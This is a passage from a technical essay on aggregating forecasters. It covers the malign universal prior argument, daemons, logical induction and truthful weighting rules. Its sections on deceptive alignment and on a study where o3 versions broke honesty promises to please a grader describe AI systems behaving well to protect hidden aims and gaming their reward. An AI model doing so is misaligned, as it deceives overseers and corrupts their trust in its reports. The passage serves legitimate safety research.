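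The inhabitants would then have to realise that they might be part of somebody's universal mixture. In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano imagines a very old human civilisation discovering that a Turing machine with 22 states describes all of physics. Its scientists have simulated huge numbers of other civilisations and know that some define simplicity in terms of Turing machines. They conclude that they may exist inside such a civilisation's calculations, and that their actions may affect its decisions.

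They also need to influence the output. The program that simulates their world turns some feature of it into bits, but they don't know which feature. Christiano suggests they could try many at once, for example by running physics experiments at unprecedented energies, arranging matter in star-sized clumps or building a quadrillion cameras, in each case encoding the bits they want the program to print.

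Finally, they look for places where somebody is about to use the mixture for an important decision, and they print the data that this person has seen so far. Christiano's original post, which the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) quotes in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, calls the first step "getting our foot in the door". When the decision comes, the inhabitants print whatever continuation serves them.

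The honest competitor is a program that simulates our universe and reads out one particular sensor. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) quotes a comparison by Wei Dai in which both worlds share the same laws of physics $P$. Write $K$ for the length of the shortest description of something. The two lengths are then roughly

$$L_{\text{honest}}=K(P)+K(\text{our start})+K(\text{our sensor}),$$

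$$L_{\text{strategic}}=K(P)+K(\text{their start})+K(\text{their channel}).$$

The strategic program has $2^{L_{\text{honest}}-L_{\text{strategic}}}$ times the honest one's weight. The description length of the laws cancels in the exponent, so the strategic program outweighs the honest one if its starting conditions and output channel have a shorter description than ours.

One reason to expect this, according to Xu, is that the honest program needs bits to pick out our sensor from everything else in the universe, most of which nobody uses to decide anything. The inhabitants of the other world can find important sensors by reasoning, which adds nothing to their program's length. Xu guesses that they can ignore all but one universe in a million to a billion, because they care only about users whose version of the mixture favours their world. Xu also guesses that they can ignore all but one decision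 in a thousand. Together, these would give their program an advantage of 30 to 40 bits, or a factor of between a billion and a trillion in weight.

He compares the detour through another world to an awkward programming language in which the user must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The language also has a command that runs quoted text as ordinary code. The shortest way to write nearly any program is to put ordinary code in quotation marks and run it, so short programs bypass any safety features the awkward language has.

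Xu makes clear that these numbers are guesses. We can conclude very little from the Game of Life's short description, because our universe may have a short description too, and only the difference in length between the two matters.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that a program that predicts correctly for a million bits and then gives false predictions should be longer than one that just predicts correctly. Xu replies that the program contains laws and starting conditions, not an instruction to lie, and that creatures that evolve when it runs decide to be accurate first and lie later.

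That reply works because the universal mixture penalizes a program only for its length, not for the number of steps it runs. *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* considers circuits, in which every step of a calculation takes up space. A daemon is an agent with goals of its own that arises inside a larger system. If a daemon reasons about whether to predict well and concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and just predict well. The post leaves open whether this intuition holds for the smallest circuit that does a given job.

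The speed prior, a related proposal, penalises programs for long running times, so a program that has to run until life evolves would lose a lot of weight. Xu thinks this might help, but he also reports an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that a fast program can run slower ones inside it. The quickest way to solve a problem may be to search for a good method and then use it, and that method may have aims of its own.

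The output channel caused a longer dispute. Christiano's critic in the *Response* discussion points out that effort and intelligence can't reveal a random fact that leaves no trace. If a machine has 80 instructions that each write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing, there are $3^{80}$ possible output rules. The inhabitants can't tell which is theirs, so no strategy can help them identify the right one with better odds than chance. Christiano accepts this but answers that most of those rules print garbage that matches nobody's data, so the inhabitants can ignore them, and that a single action can influence many of the rest. An ordinary camera on Earth is also hard to pick out, because a rule that reads exactly its bits has to be long and peculiar. In his view, a civilisation that is trying to be read will match far more output rules than a camera built without that aim.

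People disagree more about the computing resources required. The inhabitants have to simulate other civilisations, which uses resources they could devote to things they value. Xu replies that the amount of computation is largely fixed, while the number of potential targets is huge. Christiano adds that the inhabitants could make the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which would reduce their weight by about 7 bits.

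Nostalgebraist doubts that the inhabitants could do it at all. Nobody can compute the universal mixture, so they can't simulate a world in which somebody uses it, and therefore can't work out how to use their influence over it. They can simulate people who use a practical substitute, but such a substitute would favour fast programs. The inhabitants' program is extremely slow, because it simulates a whole universe to produce a few bits, so they would barely affect the substitute.

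A commenter on nostalgebraist's post answers with the example of ten experts advising a government. One of them can guess which signals the officials will trust, and can exploit this without building a copy of the government. Understanding a process well enough to manipulate it may take much less computation than running it. But the commenter concedes that a forecasting method that already made the best possible use of its computing power would not have this problem, because no agent inside it could find a way to predict with less computation. Nostalgebraist replies that approximations in self-referential problems can go badly wrong even when the error is tiny, and nobody has shown that this one doesn't.

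The inhabitants must also know which predictions matter, and if a hundred simulated civilisations push a decision in different directions, their efforts could cancel out. Xu replies that a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so one simple civilisation may outweigh the rest, and that a hundred equally strong ones could each intervene with a probability of 1%. He also mentions a defence in which the user picks the version of the mixture according to precise details of their own history. Attackers would then have to simulate that history exactly to know whether they have an advantage.

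The mixture's accuracy guarantee prevents strategic programs from distorting its forecasts indefinitely, because each distortion that turns out wrong reduces their weight and the total extra loss is bounded. But the guarantee doesn't restrict when the losses occur, so the programs could still cause a few errors at well-chosen moments, which is what Christiano's creatures want. The guarantee also requires a computable source of data, and this condition fails if the world responds to the mixture's own forecasts.

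Wyeth used to reject the argument but now sees no obvious logical errors in it. The mixture treats its data as a string that arrives from outside and doesn't assume in advance that a computer is doing the forecasting. It therefore gives a low prior probability to being connected to a robot's sensors, and may give too much weight to theories that explain this connection. But he lists many conditions for the argument to hold. The attackers' world must be simple, evolve life fairly early, have a great deal of computing power and contain creatures who care strongly about other universes. His best guess is that the universal mixture probably isn't malign in practice.

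### An oracle with no strategic members

Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) makes the argument without program lengths. In his example, humanity asks a superintelligent oracle whether to fight an alien civilisation or accept its territorial demands. The oracle always gives its honest best estimate of what the president will think of the decision in ten years.

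Ordinary reasoning suggests that war would go well. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at a decisive moment takes few resources, so most oracles with its memories may be in simulations. It thinks whoever runs them likely wants real oracles to reason this way, and will show a simulated oracle a satisfied president only if it recommends what the simulators want. The oracle estimates that most possible simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, so it recommends surrender.

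No member of Matolcsi's oracle is lying. This is partly true in Christiano's argument too, since from the user's point of view a strategic program is just a theory about where the data come from. Removing dishonest members would therefore not help Matolcsi's oracle. Matolcsi mainly blames the question humans asked. They asked for the probability of a good observation, but they cared about the consequences, which are far larger if the decision is real than if it takes place in a simulation that takes few resources to run. An oracle that weighted each possibility by how much was at stake would give the simulators little influence. Matolcsi doubts that any of this matters in the real world for now.

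### When a member knows more than the aggregator

All these stories require a member that is in some way cleverer than the system that contains it. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), Jessica Taylor asks how that could happen. In her example, an agent wants to design a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets, or simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens' design may work but secretly serve their own ends.

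In her formal version, a design is a string of bits. It works only if a hash function, which scrambles the string in a way that is hard to reverse, turns it into one that begins with 100 zeros. The design's first bit determines whether it is treacherous. The aliens know two working designs, one of each kind, and the agent knows neither. Finding one by trial and error would take about $2^{100}$ attempts, but checking one takes a single calculation. The aliens send the treacherous design. The agent verifies that it works, sees that it is treacherous and uses it anyway, because it prefers a treacherous rocket to none.

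If the agent knew what the aliens knew, it would ignore their message and pick the safe design. Taylor finds it odd that an ideal agent could run a simulation without learning the facts the simulation contains. She thinks it might be possible to design a reasoner that learns from every calculation it runs. This would fail if simulating agents with other values were the most efficient way to discover some facts and the reasoner couldn't extract those facts directly. Her model, like the exchange about experts and governments, suggests that strategic members gain leverage from knowledge the aggregator can get only through their reports.

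### Logical induction

Taylor says that a well-known theoretical reasoner has a version of this problem. The reasoner was introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016), which she wrote with Scott Garrabrant and three others. It runs a market among simple trading rules to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as the claim that a particular remote digit of pi is 7. A share in a statement pays \$1 if the statement is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for that statement.

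A trader here is any program that runs in a reasonable time and each day specifies what it would buy and sell at every possible set of prices. The construction lists all such programs and lets the first $n$ trade on day $n$. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of \$1, \$2, \$3 and so on, and shrinks a copy's trades whenever they could push its net losses beyond its budget. It also scales the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ by $2^{-k-b}$, so traders later in the list start with less influence, much as longer programs do in the universal mixture. The combined losses of all the copies therefore can never exceed \$2.

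The reasoner then chooses prices at which the copies together can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whichever undecided statements turn out to be true. Such prices exist because the traders' demands must change smoothly with the price. Over all days, the copies' combined profit stays below \$1.

This makes the market impossible to exploit. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. If a trader could do this, a copy of it with a large enough budget would earn unlimited profits, while everyone else's losses would total at most \$2. The combined profit would then exceed \$1, which the prices rule out. Prices therefore settle down over time and eventually come to reflect any pattern an efficient trading rule could profit from. If no such rule can predict a sequence of digits better than chance, the price of each digit ends up near 10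 cents.

None of this depends on a trader's motives. The list includes rules that forecast well for a thousand days and then spend everything on moving a single price. Profits make this easier because a budget limits net losses, so a copy that has gained \$50 can later lose \$50 more than it could at the start. The theorem rules out a mispricing that some trader could profit from without limit, but it allows any finite number of large errors, with no deadline for the last one.

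Traders in this market can only affect prices. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has proposed a model of the mind in which traders can also buy actions. These traders earn money by predicting what the agent will observe or by taking actions that lead to reward. They spend it on bids to control the agent's behaviour for a set number of steps, on votes about which outcomes count as valuable, and on the computing time they use. The model is therefore designed to give accurate forecasters power over what the agent does and wants.

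A commenter objected that a wealthy trader could vote to reward something easy and then go on collecting the reward. Ngo answered that other traders would notice the easy money and bid up the price of the necessary actions, so the wealthy trader would have to choose something that only it could do. He would also make each extra vote less effective than the last. The commenter replied that a trader that already owned most of the money could keep outbidding the others even on a task they could all do, unless the system regularly gave money to other traders at random. Ngo allowed that something like this happens to people who join cults and then look for evidence that the cult is right. He saw it as a risk that the design's settings could reduce but probably not eliminate. His proposal is an informal sketch, and neither position has been proved.

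### Aims that arise in training

Training a real machine-learning system also selects by performance, though not from a list of every program. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argues that training could produce a model that is itself an optimiser, one that searches for ways to achieve some internal objective. Training rewards good behaviour on the training data, which many different objectives can produce. In the paper's most worrying case, called deceptive alignment, the model has a long-term objective and can predict that it will be modified if it performs badly. It behaves well to protect its objective and stops once the danger of modification has passed. D, in the pool at the start of this section, behaves the same way.

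Experiments now give some evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend on how the trainer scores it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies language models trained by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that does what they intend cannot be distinguished from one that does whatever the grader rewards.

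To separate them, the researchers changed what the models believed by training two copies of one model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader wanted one thing and the company's leadership another, and the other set implied the reverse. Any difference in how the copies then behaved measured how much the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader. The researchers did not state the grader's wishes in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

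They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could finish a coding job only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents had implied that the grader rewarded finishing the job, and 9% when they had implied that it rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader during training, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

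The 87% needs careful interpretation, because the late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any documents. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader valued honesty. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents also made honesty more prominent in general. Their measure can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, and only the second resembles a member that is building up weight to use later.

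They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

Two recent works offer possible explanations for why such traits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait correlates with success. It reports experiments on a simple policy trained to choose from a fixed list of actions. Each action has a hidden quality that determines its reward and a label that marks whether it has the trait. Only the correlation between trait and quality varies, while the reward function stays fixed. A trait becomes more common when it correlates positively with quality and rarer when it correlates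 negatively.

The same equation holds exactly for the weights in a Bayesian mixture. Let $z_i$ be 1 if member $i$ has hidden aims and 0 if it doesn't, so that $Z=\sum_i w_i z_i$ is the strategic members' share of the weight. After outcome $y$, Bayes' rule changes this share by

$$Z'-Z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_w\big(z_i,\;p_i(y)\big)}{P(y)},$$

where the covariance weights each member by $w_i$. If strategic and honest members forecast equally well, the covariance is zero and the share stays put. If strategic members happen to be better forecasters for some unrelated reason, perhaps because more capable systems are also more likely to have aims, their share grows even though the aims contribute nothing.

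In reinforcement learning, variety in the training tasks may create such a link. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, even very rare reward-seeking comes to dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. On a log-log plot of initial reward-seeking against task variety, the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line.

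A simplified calculation shows how this can work. Suppose a habit specific to one task starts out 10,000 times as likely as a general strategy of asking what the grader wants, a lead of 9.2 nats. Both earn full reward, and training adds 12 nats in total to whatever it reinforces. If there is only one task, both gain 12 nats and the habit keeps its lead. If there are ten equally common tasks and each needs its own habit, the general strategy still gains 12 nats because it applies to all of them, but each habit gains only 1.2. The general strategy ends up ahead by 1.6 nats, or about 5 to 1.

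Only part of this applies to accuracy weighting, despite the shared mathematics. Reinforcement learning alters the model itself, so a trait can appear or grow stronger during training. An aggregator changes only its members' weights, so strategic members have to be in the pool from the start, unless the members are themselves trained systems. The point about variety should still apply if the members forecast on many subjects, because a member with one method that works on all of them gains weight faster than specialists that are each good at a single subject. Such a method need not involve any aims, since it could be general knowledge of statistics.

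The scoring also differs. Højmark's models could gain by giving the grader what it rewarded, which might differ from what the developers wanted. A weather forecast is scored against the actual weather, so a member scores best by forecasting the weather correctly. The score can depart from the facts only if somebody has to judge what happened, as when a committee rules on whether a ceasefire held. Members then gain weight by forecasting the committee's ruling, and a member that forecasts the facts loses weight to them whenever the ruling differs from the facts.

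## Members that misreport to gain weight

A member that wants weight may gain by misreporting its belief, even if its score depends on the weather, which nobody can affect. Under the shared update rule, honest reporting makes its weight grow fastest in the long run relative to any single rival's. But its share of the total weight also depends on the combined forecast, which includes its own report. How much it can gain by misreporting depends on how much weight it already has, what exactly it wants from that weight and how the aggregator updates.

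### A trader who knows that she moves the price

The basic market selection theorems, including Sandroni's, assume that traders ignore their own effect on prices. Leoni's *Market Power, Survival and Accuracy of Predictions in Financial Markets* drops this assumption for one trader. This trader knows how everybody else's demand responds to prices and plans her trades accordingly, as a hedge fund or a central bank might. The others take prices as given, and Leoni treats them as one representative trader, called the market.

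Leoni's example has two possible states, h and l, and the probability of h tends to one over time. The other traders know this, but the manipulator believes that the probability of l tends to one. She therefore sells them her claims to consumption in h, which she considers nearly worthless, and buys claims to consumption in l. Her power over prices lets her trade on terms she likes, but each manipulation that looks profitable to her moves more of her consumption out of h. Since h occurs in nearly every period, she ends up with nothing.

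The general theorem assumes complete markets, equal discount factors and incomes that stay between two positive limits. If the market's predictions eventually become accurate, the manipulator survives if hers do too and otherwise vanishes. Her survival depends, as a small trader's does, on the probability she gave to the actual history relative to the market's. Blume and Easley's theorem does not cover this case because her trades generally keep the economy from being Pareto optimal.

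Leoni needs two more assumptions about how the market responds to her. Let $u$ be the market's utility function and $c$ its consumption. First, $c\,u'(c)$ must stay below a fixed limit, which prevents the manipulator from extracting unlimited wealth by making goods scarce. Second, if $B$ is the upper limit on each trader's income, there must be some $\varepsilon>0$ such that

$$-\frac{u'(x)}{u''(x)}>x-B+\varepsilon$$

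for every $x$ from zero to slightly more than $2B$. This keeps relative prices within bounds. Logarithmic utility satisfies both conditions, since $c\,u'(c)$ is then always 1. A market with relative risk aversion of 2 fails the first, because $c\,u'(c)$ is then $1/c$, which has no limit as consumption falls to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover markets whose traders are noticeably more cautious than Kelly's gambler.

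In this theorem, "accurate" describes the manipulator's beliefs, not her trades. She keeps her power over prices if her beliefs are right and loses it if they are wrong, but the theorem does not require her to trade toward the prices she believes are right.

### A strategy that no rival can drive out

In Drokin and Zhitlukhin's *Relative growth optimal strategies in an asset market game* (2020), every investor can act strategically, basing its bets on the whole history of the game, including others' past bets. Prices adjust to the money staked. The model extends a 2013 model by Amir, Evstigneev and Schenk-Hoppé, in which investors put all their wealth into assets in every round. In that case, an investor can keep its share of total wealth above some positive level, whatever the other investors do, by dividing its money among the assets in proportion to each asset's expected share of the total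 payoff. In a betting market, where only the ticket on the actual outcome pays, this means splitting the money in proportion to the true probabilities.

The betting market allows a short proof. Suppose a member knows the true distribution $q$ and reports it. Its weight changes from $w$ to $w\,q_y/P(y)$ when $y$ occurs, so the expected change in the logarithm of its weight is

$$\sum_y q_y\ln\frac{q_y}{P(y)}=I_q(P).$$

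This is the relative entropy of the combined forecast, which is never negative, no matter who moved that forecast or why. The logarithm of the share therefore never falls on average, and it can't exceed zero, so it must settle at a finite level. This means the weight can't tend to zero.

Drokin and Zhitlukhin also show that such a member's share of the wealth tends to one if the squared difference between its bets and the wealth-weighted average of everyone else's, summed over all rounds, is infinite. The rest of the pool can therefore distort its bets for a thousand rounds, but it keeps a share in the long run only if its average bet converges to the true probabilities. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 each day, an honest member that knows this starts with 10% of the weight, and everyone else always reports 0.8. The honest member typically has more than half the weight after about 78 days.

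This strategy does not always give the best result in a single round. Drokin and Zhitlukhin give an example in which three investors have \$1 each and can hold cash or buy one asset that is certain to pay \$1. The first investor follows the survival strategy and puts a third of its money into the asset. If the second investor puts in everything, the asset becomes overpriced, and the first ends the round with about 92 cents. The third investor, which keeps all its money in cash, still has \$1.

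### The best report for a large member

A similar gap between safety and short-run advantage exists in the ordinary betting market, and it widens as a member grows. Suppose a member has weight $w$ and believes the chance of rain is $b$. It knows that the other members' weighted average forecast is $m$. If it reports $x$, the combined forecast is $P=wx+(1-w)m$. Suppose it wants to maximise the expected logarithm of its weight after the next round. Leaving out a constant, this is

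$$b\ln\frac{x}{P}+(1-b)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-P}.$$

A price taker would treat $P$ as fixed and report $b$. But raising $x$ by one unit raises $P$ by $w$, so the condition for the best report is

$$b\left(\frac1x-\frac wP\right)=(1-b)\left(\frac1{1-x}-\frac w{1-P}\right).$$

Since $P-wx=(1-w)m$, the left side equals $b(1-w)m/(xP)$, and the right side simplifies in the same way. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{x\,P}{(1-x)(1-P)}=\frac{b\,m}{(1-b)(1-m)}.$$

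For each outcome, the member's best report $x$ times the price $P$ is proportional to its belief times the others' forecast $m$. For a tiny member, $P$ is almost equal to $m$, so the best report is its belief. For a member with nearly all the weight, $P$ is almost equal to $x$, so the best odds to report are the geometric mean of its own odds and the others'.

The table shows the result for a member that believes the chance of rain is 0.8 when the others forecast 0.5.

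| Member's weight | Best report | Combined forecast if it reports 0.8 | Combined forecast with its best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.781 | 0.530 | 0.528 |
| 0.50 | 0.719 | 0.650 | 0.610 |
| 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.770 | 0.658 |
| 0.99 | 0.668 | 0.797 | 0.666 |

A member with 90% of the weight can gain only a little more but can lose a lot. If it reports 0.8, its weight rises to 0.935 on a rainy day and falls to 0.783 on a dry one. If it reports 0.675, its weight rises to 0.924 or falls to 0.854. The lower report gives up a little weight on a rainy day to keep much more on a dry one, so the expected logarithm of the member's weight rises by 0.0105 nats instead of 0.0026.

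This hurts the aggregator far more than it helps the member. If the true chance of rain is 0.8, the combined forecast's relative entropy rises from 0.003 to 0.049 nats per round. The member's best report always lies between its own belief and the others' forecast, so a member with this motive understates its information but never pushes the forecast to an extreme.

This is consistent with the survival results, which guarantee that honest betting keeps a positive share against any rivals. The formula instead gives the best single report against rivals whose forecast is known. If the rivals stay at 0.5, the large member ends up with all the weight whether it is honest or shades its report. Its log odds against them grow by 0.193 nats a round if it is honest and by 0.154 if it shades, so shading makes its weight grow more slowly but more steadily.

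An honest twin with the same belief would gain on the shading member by 0.039 nats a round. If that went on forever, the shading member would vanish, as the theorems require. But the twin also displaces the members at 0.5, so $m$ rises towards 0.8, and when $m$ equals $b$ the formula gives an honest report. A twin that starts with a thousandth of the weight of the members at 0.5 catches up with them after about 36 rounds on average. By the time the shading fades, the large member's weight relative to the twin has fallen by roughly a factor of four, and it falls no further. This agrees with another result from Drokin and Zhitlukhin: if everybody else uses the survival strategy, no investor can raise its expected share by departing from it.

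### Members that want expected weight

The result changes if a member wants the largest expected weight instead of the largest expected logarithm. Under Bayes' rule, a small member's expected weight after the next round is

$$w\left[b\,\frac{x}{m}+(1-b)\frac{1-x}{1-m}\right].$$

This is linear in $x$, so the best report is 1 if $b$ is greater than $m$ and 0 if it is smaller. With a belief of 0.8 and rivals at 0.5, an honest report multiplies the member's weight by 1.36 on average, and a report of 1 multiplies it by 1.6. But a member that reports 1 also has a 20% chance of losing all its weight in each round, so its chance of lasting twenty rounds is just over 1%. It behaves like the gambler in Kelly's paper who stakes all his money on every tip. Bayes' rule soon eliminates such members, but until then they report certainty to the aggregator when they are not certain.

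Most research on truthful weighting rules concerns members that want to maximize their expected weight. Roughgarden and Schrijvers, in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, use FiveThirtyEight as their main example. The website combined opinion polls, weighted pollsters partly by past performance and published their ratings. A pollster with a low rating can lose business. They also cite evidence that real forecasters misreport, though for a different reason. Weather forecasters who serve the public may announce a 25% chance of rain when they believe it is 5%, because people dislike unexpected rain.

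In their model, the aggregator multiplies a member's weight by a factor $f(p,r)$, where $p$ is the reported probability and $r$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The member chooses $p$ to maximise the expected factor, so the weighting rule is truthful exactly when $f$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when the member reports its belief.

Quadratic loss, $(p-r)^2$, gives a proper rule. A member that believes 0.8 expects a loss of $0.8(1-p)^2+0.2p^2$, which is smallest at $p=0.8$, so the factor $1-\eta(p-r)^2$ rewards honesty. Under absolute loss, $|p-r|$, the same member expects a loss of $0.8-0.6p$, which is smallest at $p=1$, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Bayes' rule has the same defect for a yes-or-no event, because its factor is $1-|p-r|$.

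An aggregator judged by absolute loss might try to prevent misreporting by updating weights with a proper rule. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that this helps but can't fully solve the problem. Consider one member that always reports 0.5 and another that always reports 0 or 1 and is right half the time. Both have an average absolute loss of 0.5. A strictly proper rule must give the first member a higher average score, because otherwise a member that believed 0.5 could expect to score at least as well by reporting 0 or 1. The weights therefore don't exactly track absolute loss, and an adversary who chooses the beliefs and outcomes can exploit the difference.

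The size of this effect depends on whether the aggregator can randomise. If it must always predict 0 or 1 and members are honest, the classical algorithm's total loss is at most about twice the best member's. When members report strategically, the algorithm can lose four times as much as the best member would have lost by its true beliefs. The spherical rule, which is proper, reduces the worst case to $2+\sqrt2$, or about 3.4 times. If the aggregator can randomise and members are honest, its average regret per round tends to zero. With strategic members and absolute loss, no truthful rule of this kind can achieve that. Untruthful rules can't achieve it either if members' best reports change continuously with their beliefs or do not strictly increase with them. The best randomised rule in the paper guarantees a loss of at most 2.62 times the best member's.

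These are worst cases. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also simulated ten members that switched at random between a well-informed state and a poorly informed one. After 200,000 rounds, the truthful rules had lost about 0.3% more than the best member, while the standard rule, with members reporting only 0 or 1, had lost 14% more.

### The effect of rescaling the weights

In Roughgarden and Schrijvers' model, members care about their weight before the aggregator rescales the weights to sum to one. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) argue in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that a strategic member should care about its share of the total weight instead, because doubling everyone's weight gives nobody more influence. When members care about their share, even quadratic loss no longer guarantees honesty.

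The multiplicative weights algorithm can reward misreporting. It multiplies each member's weight by $1-\eta\ell$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\ell$ is the member's loss, and then rescales the weights. Suppose one member believes the chance of an event is 0.5 and all the others report 0. If the event happens, the others lose a lot of weight, so each unit of weight the first member keeps becomes a larger share of the total. If the event doesn't happen, the others lose nothing. A low loss is therefore worth more to the first member when the event happens, so it reports more than 0.5. With 100 equally weighted members and a learning rate of 0.5, its best report is about 0.66, which raises its expected share by about 1.5% compared with reporting honestly. With a learning rate of 0.01, its best report is only about 0.503.

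The remedy that Freeman and colleagues propose, called Weighted-Score Update, comes from wagering mechanisms, in which people stake money on their forecasts and divide the pot according to accuracy. Each member stakes a fraction $\eta$ of its weight, and the new weight is

$$w_i'=w_i\Big(1-\eta\big(\ell_i-\textstyle\sum_j w_j\ell_j\big)\Big).$$

A member gains weight if its loss is below the weighted average and loses weight if its loss is above it. The new weights sum to one without rescaling. Counting its effect on the average, member $i$'s loss contributes $-\eta w_i(1-w_i)\ell_i$ to its new weight. Only the loss in that term depends on the outcome, so the member maximises its expected weight by minimising its expected loss. If the loss is quadratic, or any other proper loss between 0 and 1, the member does this by reporting its belief. This holds whatever the member's weight. Mortazavi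 and colleagues observe that every truthful rule that computes new weights only from the old weights, the reports and the outcome must be a wagering mechanism that pays out exactly what it takes in.

The linear rule learns more slowly than Bayes' rule. In the first rain example, a rainy day raises A's weight from 0.5 to 0.62 under Bayes' rule, but only to about 0.53 under the linear rule with quadratic loss and a learning rate of 0.5. Over $T$ rounds with $K$ members, the linear rule's regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$. Under quadratic loss, Hedge's regret can stay below a constant multiple of $\ln K$ for any number of rounds, but Hedge is not truthful. Freeman and colleagues leave open whether a truthful rule can do equally well.

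The researchers compared the linear rule's regret with that of multiplicative weights and Hedge, using public forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest on American football games. Each season had 267 games. In 2018–19, 15,702 people took part and 302 of them forecast every game. In 2019–20, 15,140 took part and 375 forecast every game. For each group size, the researchers drew ten groups from those who had forecast every game and ran every algorithm 50 times on each group. The linear rule and multiplicative weights had almost identical regret, and Hedge had less than both.

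The experiment is more informative here than the theory. With five forecasters and 267 games, the theoretical bound allows a regret of about 41, when forecasting 50% for every game would have given a total loss of only 67. But all the algorithms received the same reports, so the test measures how much accuracy a truthful rule loses when people don't change their behaviour. It leaves out the accuracy the rule would gain by making people more honest.

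### Members that plan ahead

A member like D, which gathers weight for later use, plans more than one round ahead. Freeman and colleagues show that the linear rule isn't exactly truthful for such members. In their example, two members start with equal weight. The first believes 0.7 in the first round and 0.6 in the second, while its rival reports 0.4 and then 0. The first member expects to gain weight in the second round in proportion to $w(1-w)$, where $w$ is its weight at the start of that round. This is largest at $w=0.5$, so large changes in weight in the first round would reduce the expected gain. The member therefore does slightly better by moving its first report towards its rival's, which makes those changes smaller.

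The incentive is tiny. With a learning rate of 0.5, a member's best first report is about 0.694 instead of 0.7, which raises its expected weight by about four millionths. Freeman and colleagues leave open whether longer games can produce larger incentives.

Members may also report honestly enough under Hedge in practice. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) describes a 2021 result by Rafael Frongillo and three co-authors about members that care about every future round. Under Hedge, such members always do best by reporting within a distance of order $1/\sqrt T$ of their beliefs, and the regret is still of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$. Over 10,000 rounds, $1/\sqrt T$ is 0.01. Bayes' rule, which has a learning rate of 1, does not keep reports close to beliefs in this way, and its weight-seeking members make extreme reports.

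Sadeghi and Fazel study an aggregator that picks several members in each round. Running the linear rule with one weight for every possible team would be truthful, but choosing teams of five from 50 members would require over two million weights. They instead add random noise to each member's total loss and choose the members with the lowest results. This method is approximately truthful if the noise comes from a Laplace distribution, but not if it comes from a normal distribution.

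Freeman and colleagues later proposed ELF-X, which they proved is exactly truthful for members that plan ahead. It runs a lottery for each past event, in which members with lower losses have a better chance of winning, and the aggregator follows the member with the most wins. A report affects only the lottery for its own event. Honesty gives a member the best chance of winning that lottery, and an extra win can never hurt. In their tests, the method's regret seemed to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, but they couldn't prove that it always does. On the football data it did worse than the linear rule, especially with many forecasters.

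Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, found the first method with both proofs. Their lottery gives penalties instead of rewards. For each past round, the aggregator picks one member at random and gives it a penalty point with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac14\ell$, where $\ell$ is the member's loss in that round. It then follows the member with the fewest points. The proof of truthfulness requires the aggregator to rerun all the past lotteries before every new round.

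Reversing the lottery makes the leader more stable. A winning point can go to any other member and move it past the leader. If one randomly chosen member can receive a penalty instead, the leader can lose its place only when it is chosen, which happens on average once every $N$ rounds with $N$ members. The regret bound depends on how often the leader changes, so fewer changes improve it.

The method's expected regret is of order $\sqrt{TN}\log T$ if there are at least as many rounds as members. With honest members, the best possible order is $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. For 100 members, $\sqrt N$ is 10 and $\sqrt{\ln N}$ is about 2.1, so ensuring truthfulness adds considerable regret in a large pool. The extra regret arises because each lottery uses only one member's loss. Giving every member an independent draw in each round would remove the factor of $\sqrt N$, but Komiyama and colleagues prove that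 the method would no longer be truthful, even with two members and two rounds. They conjecture that every truthful method of this kind must have regret of at least order $\sqrt{TN}$.

The guarantee covers members that care about any combination of future rounds, including a member that only wants to be chosen in one particular round. D could therefore be waiting for a single important day, and until then it would still do best by reporting what it believes. The guarantee doesn't cover what D does with its weight on that day, because it concerns only how members gain weight.

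The guarantee also assumes belief independence, which means that each member believes the outcome and the other members' reports in one round are independent of those in every other round. Komiyama and colleagues explain how honesty can fail without this assumption. Suppose a member has one rival and believes that if the rival does badly in the first round, it will keep doing badly. If the rival does well at first, the member has no chance of overtaking it. The member's first report therefore matters only if the rival does badly, so the member should choose its report for that case. If the rival has forecast a 90% chance of rain, it does badly only if the day stays dry, so the member should forecast dry weather even if it thinks rain is likely.

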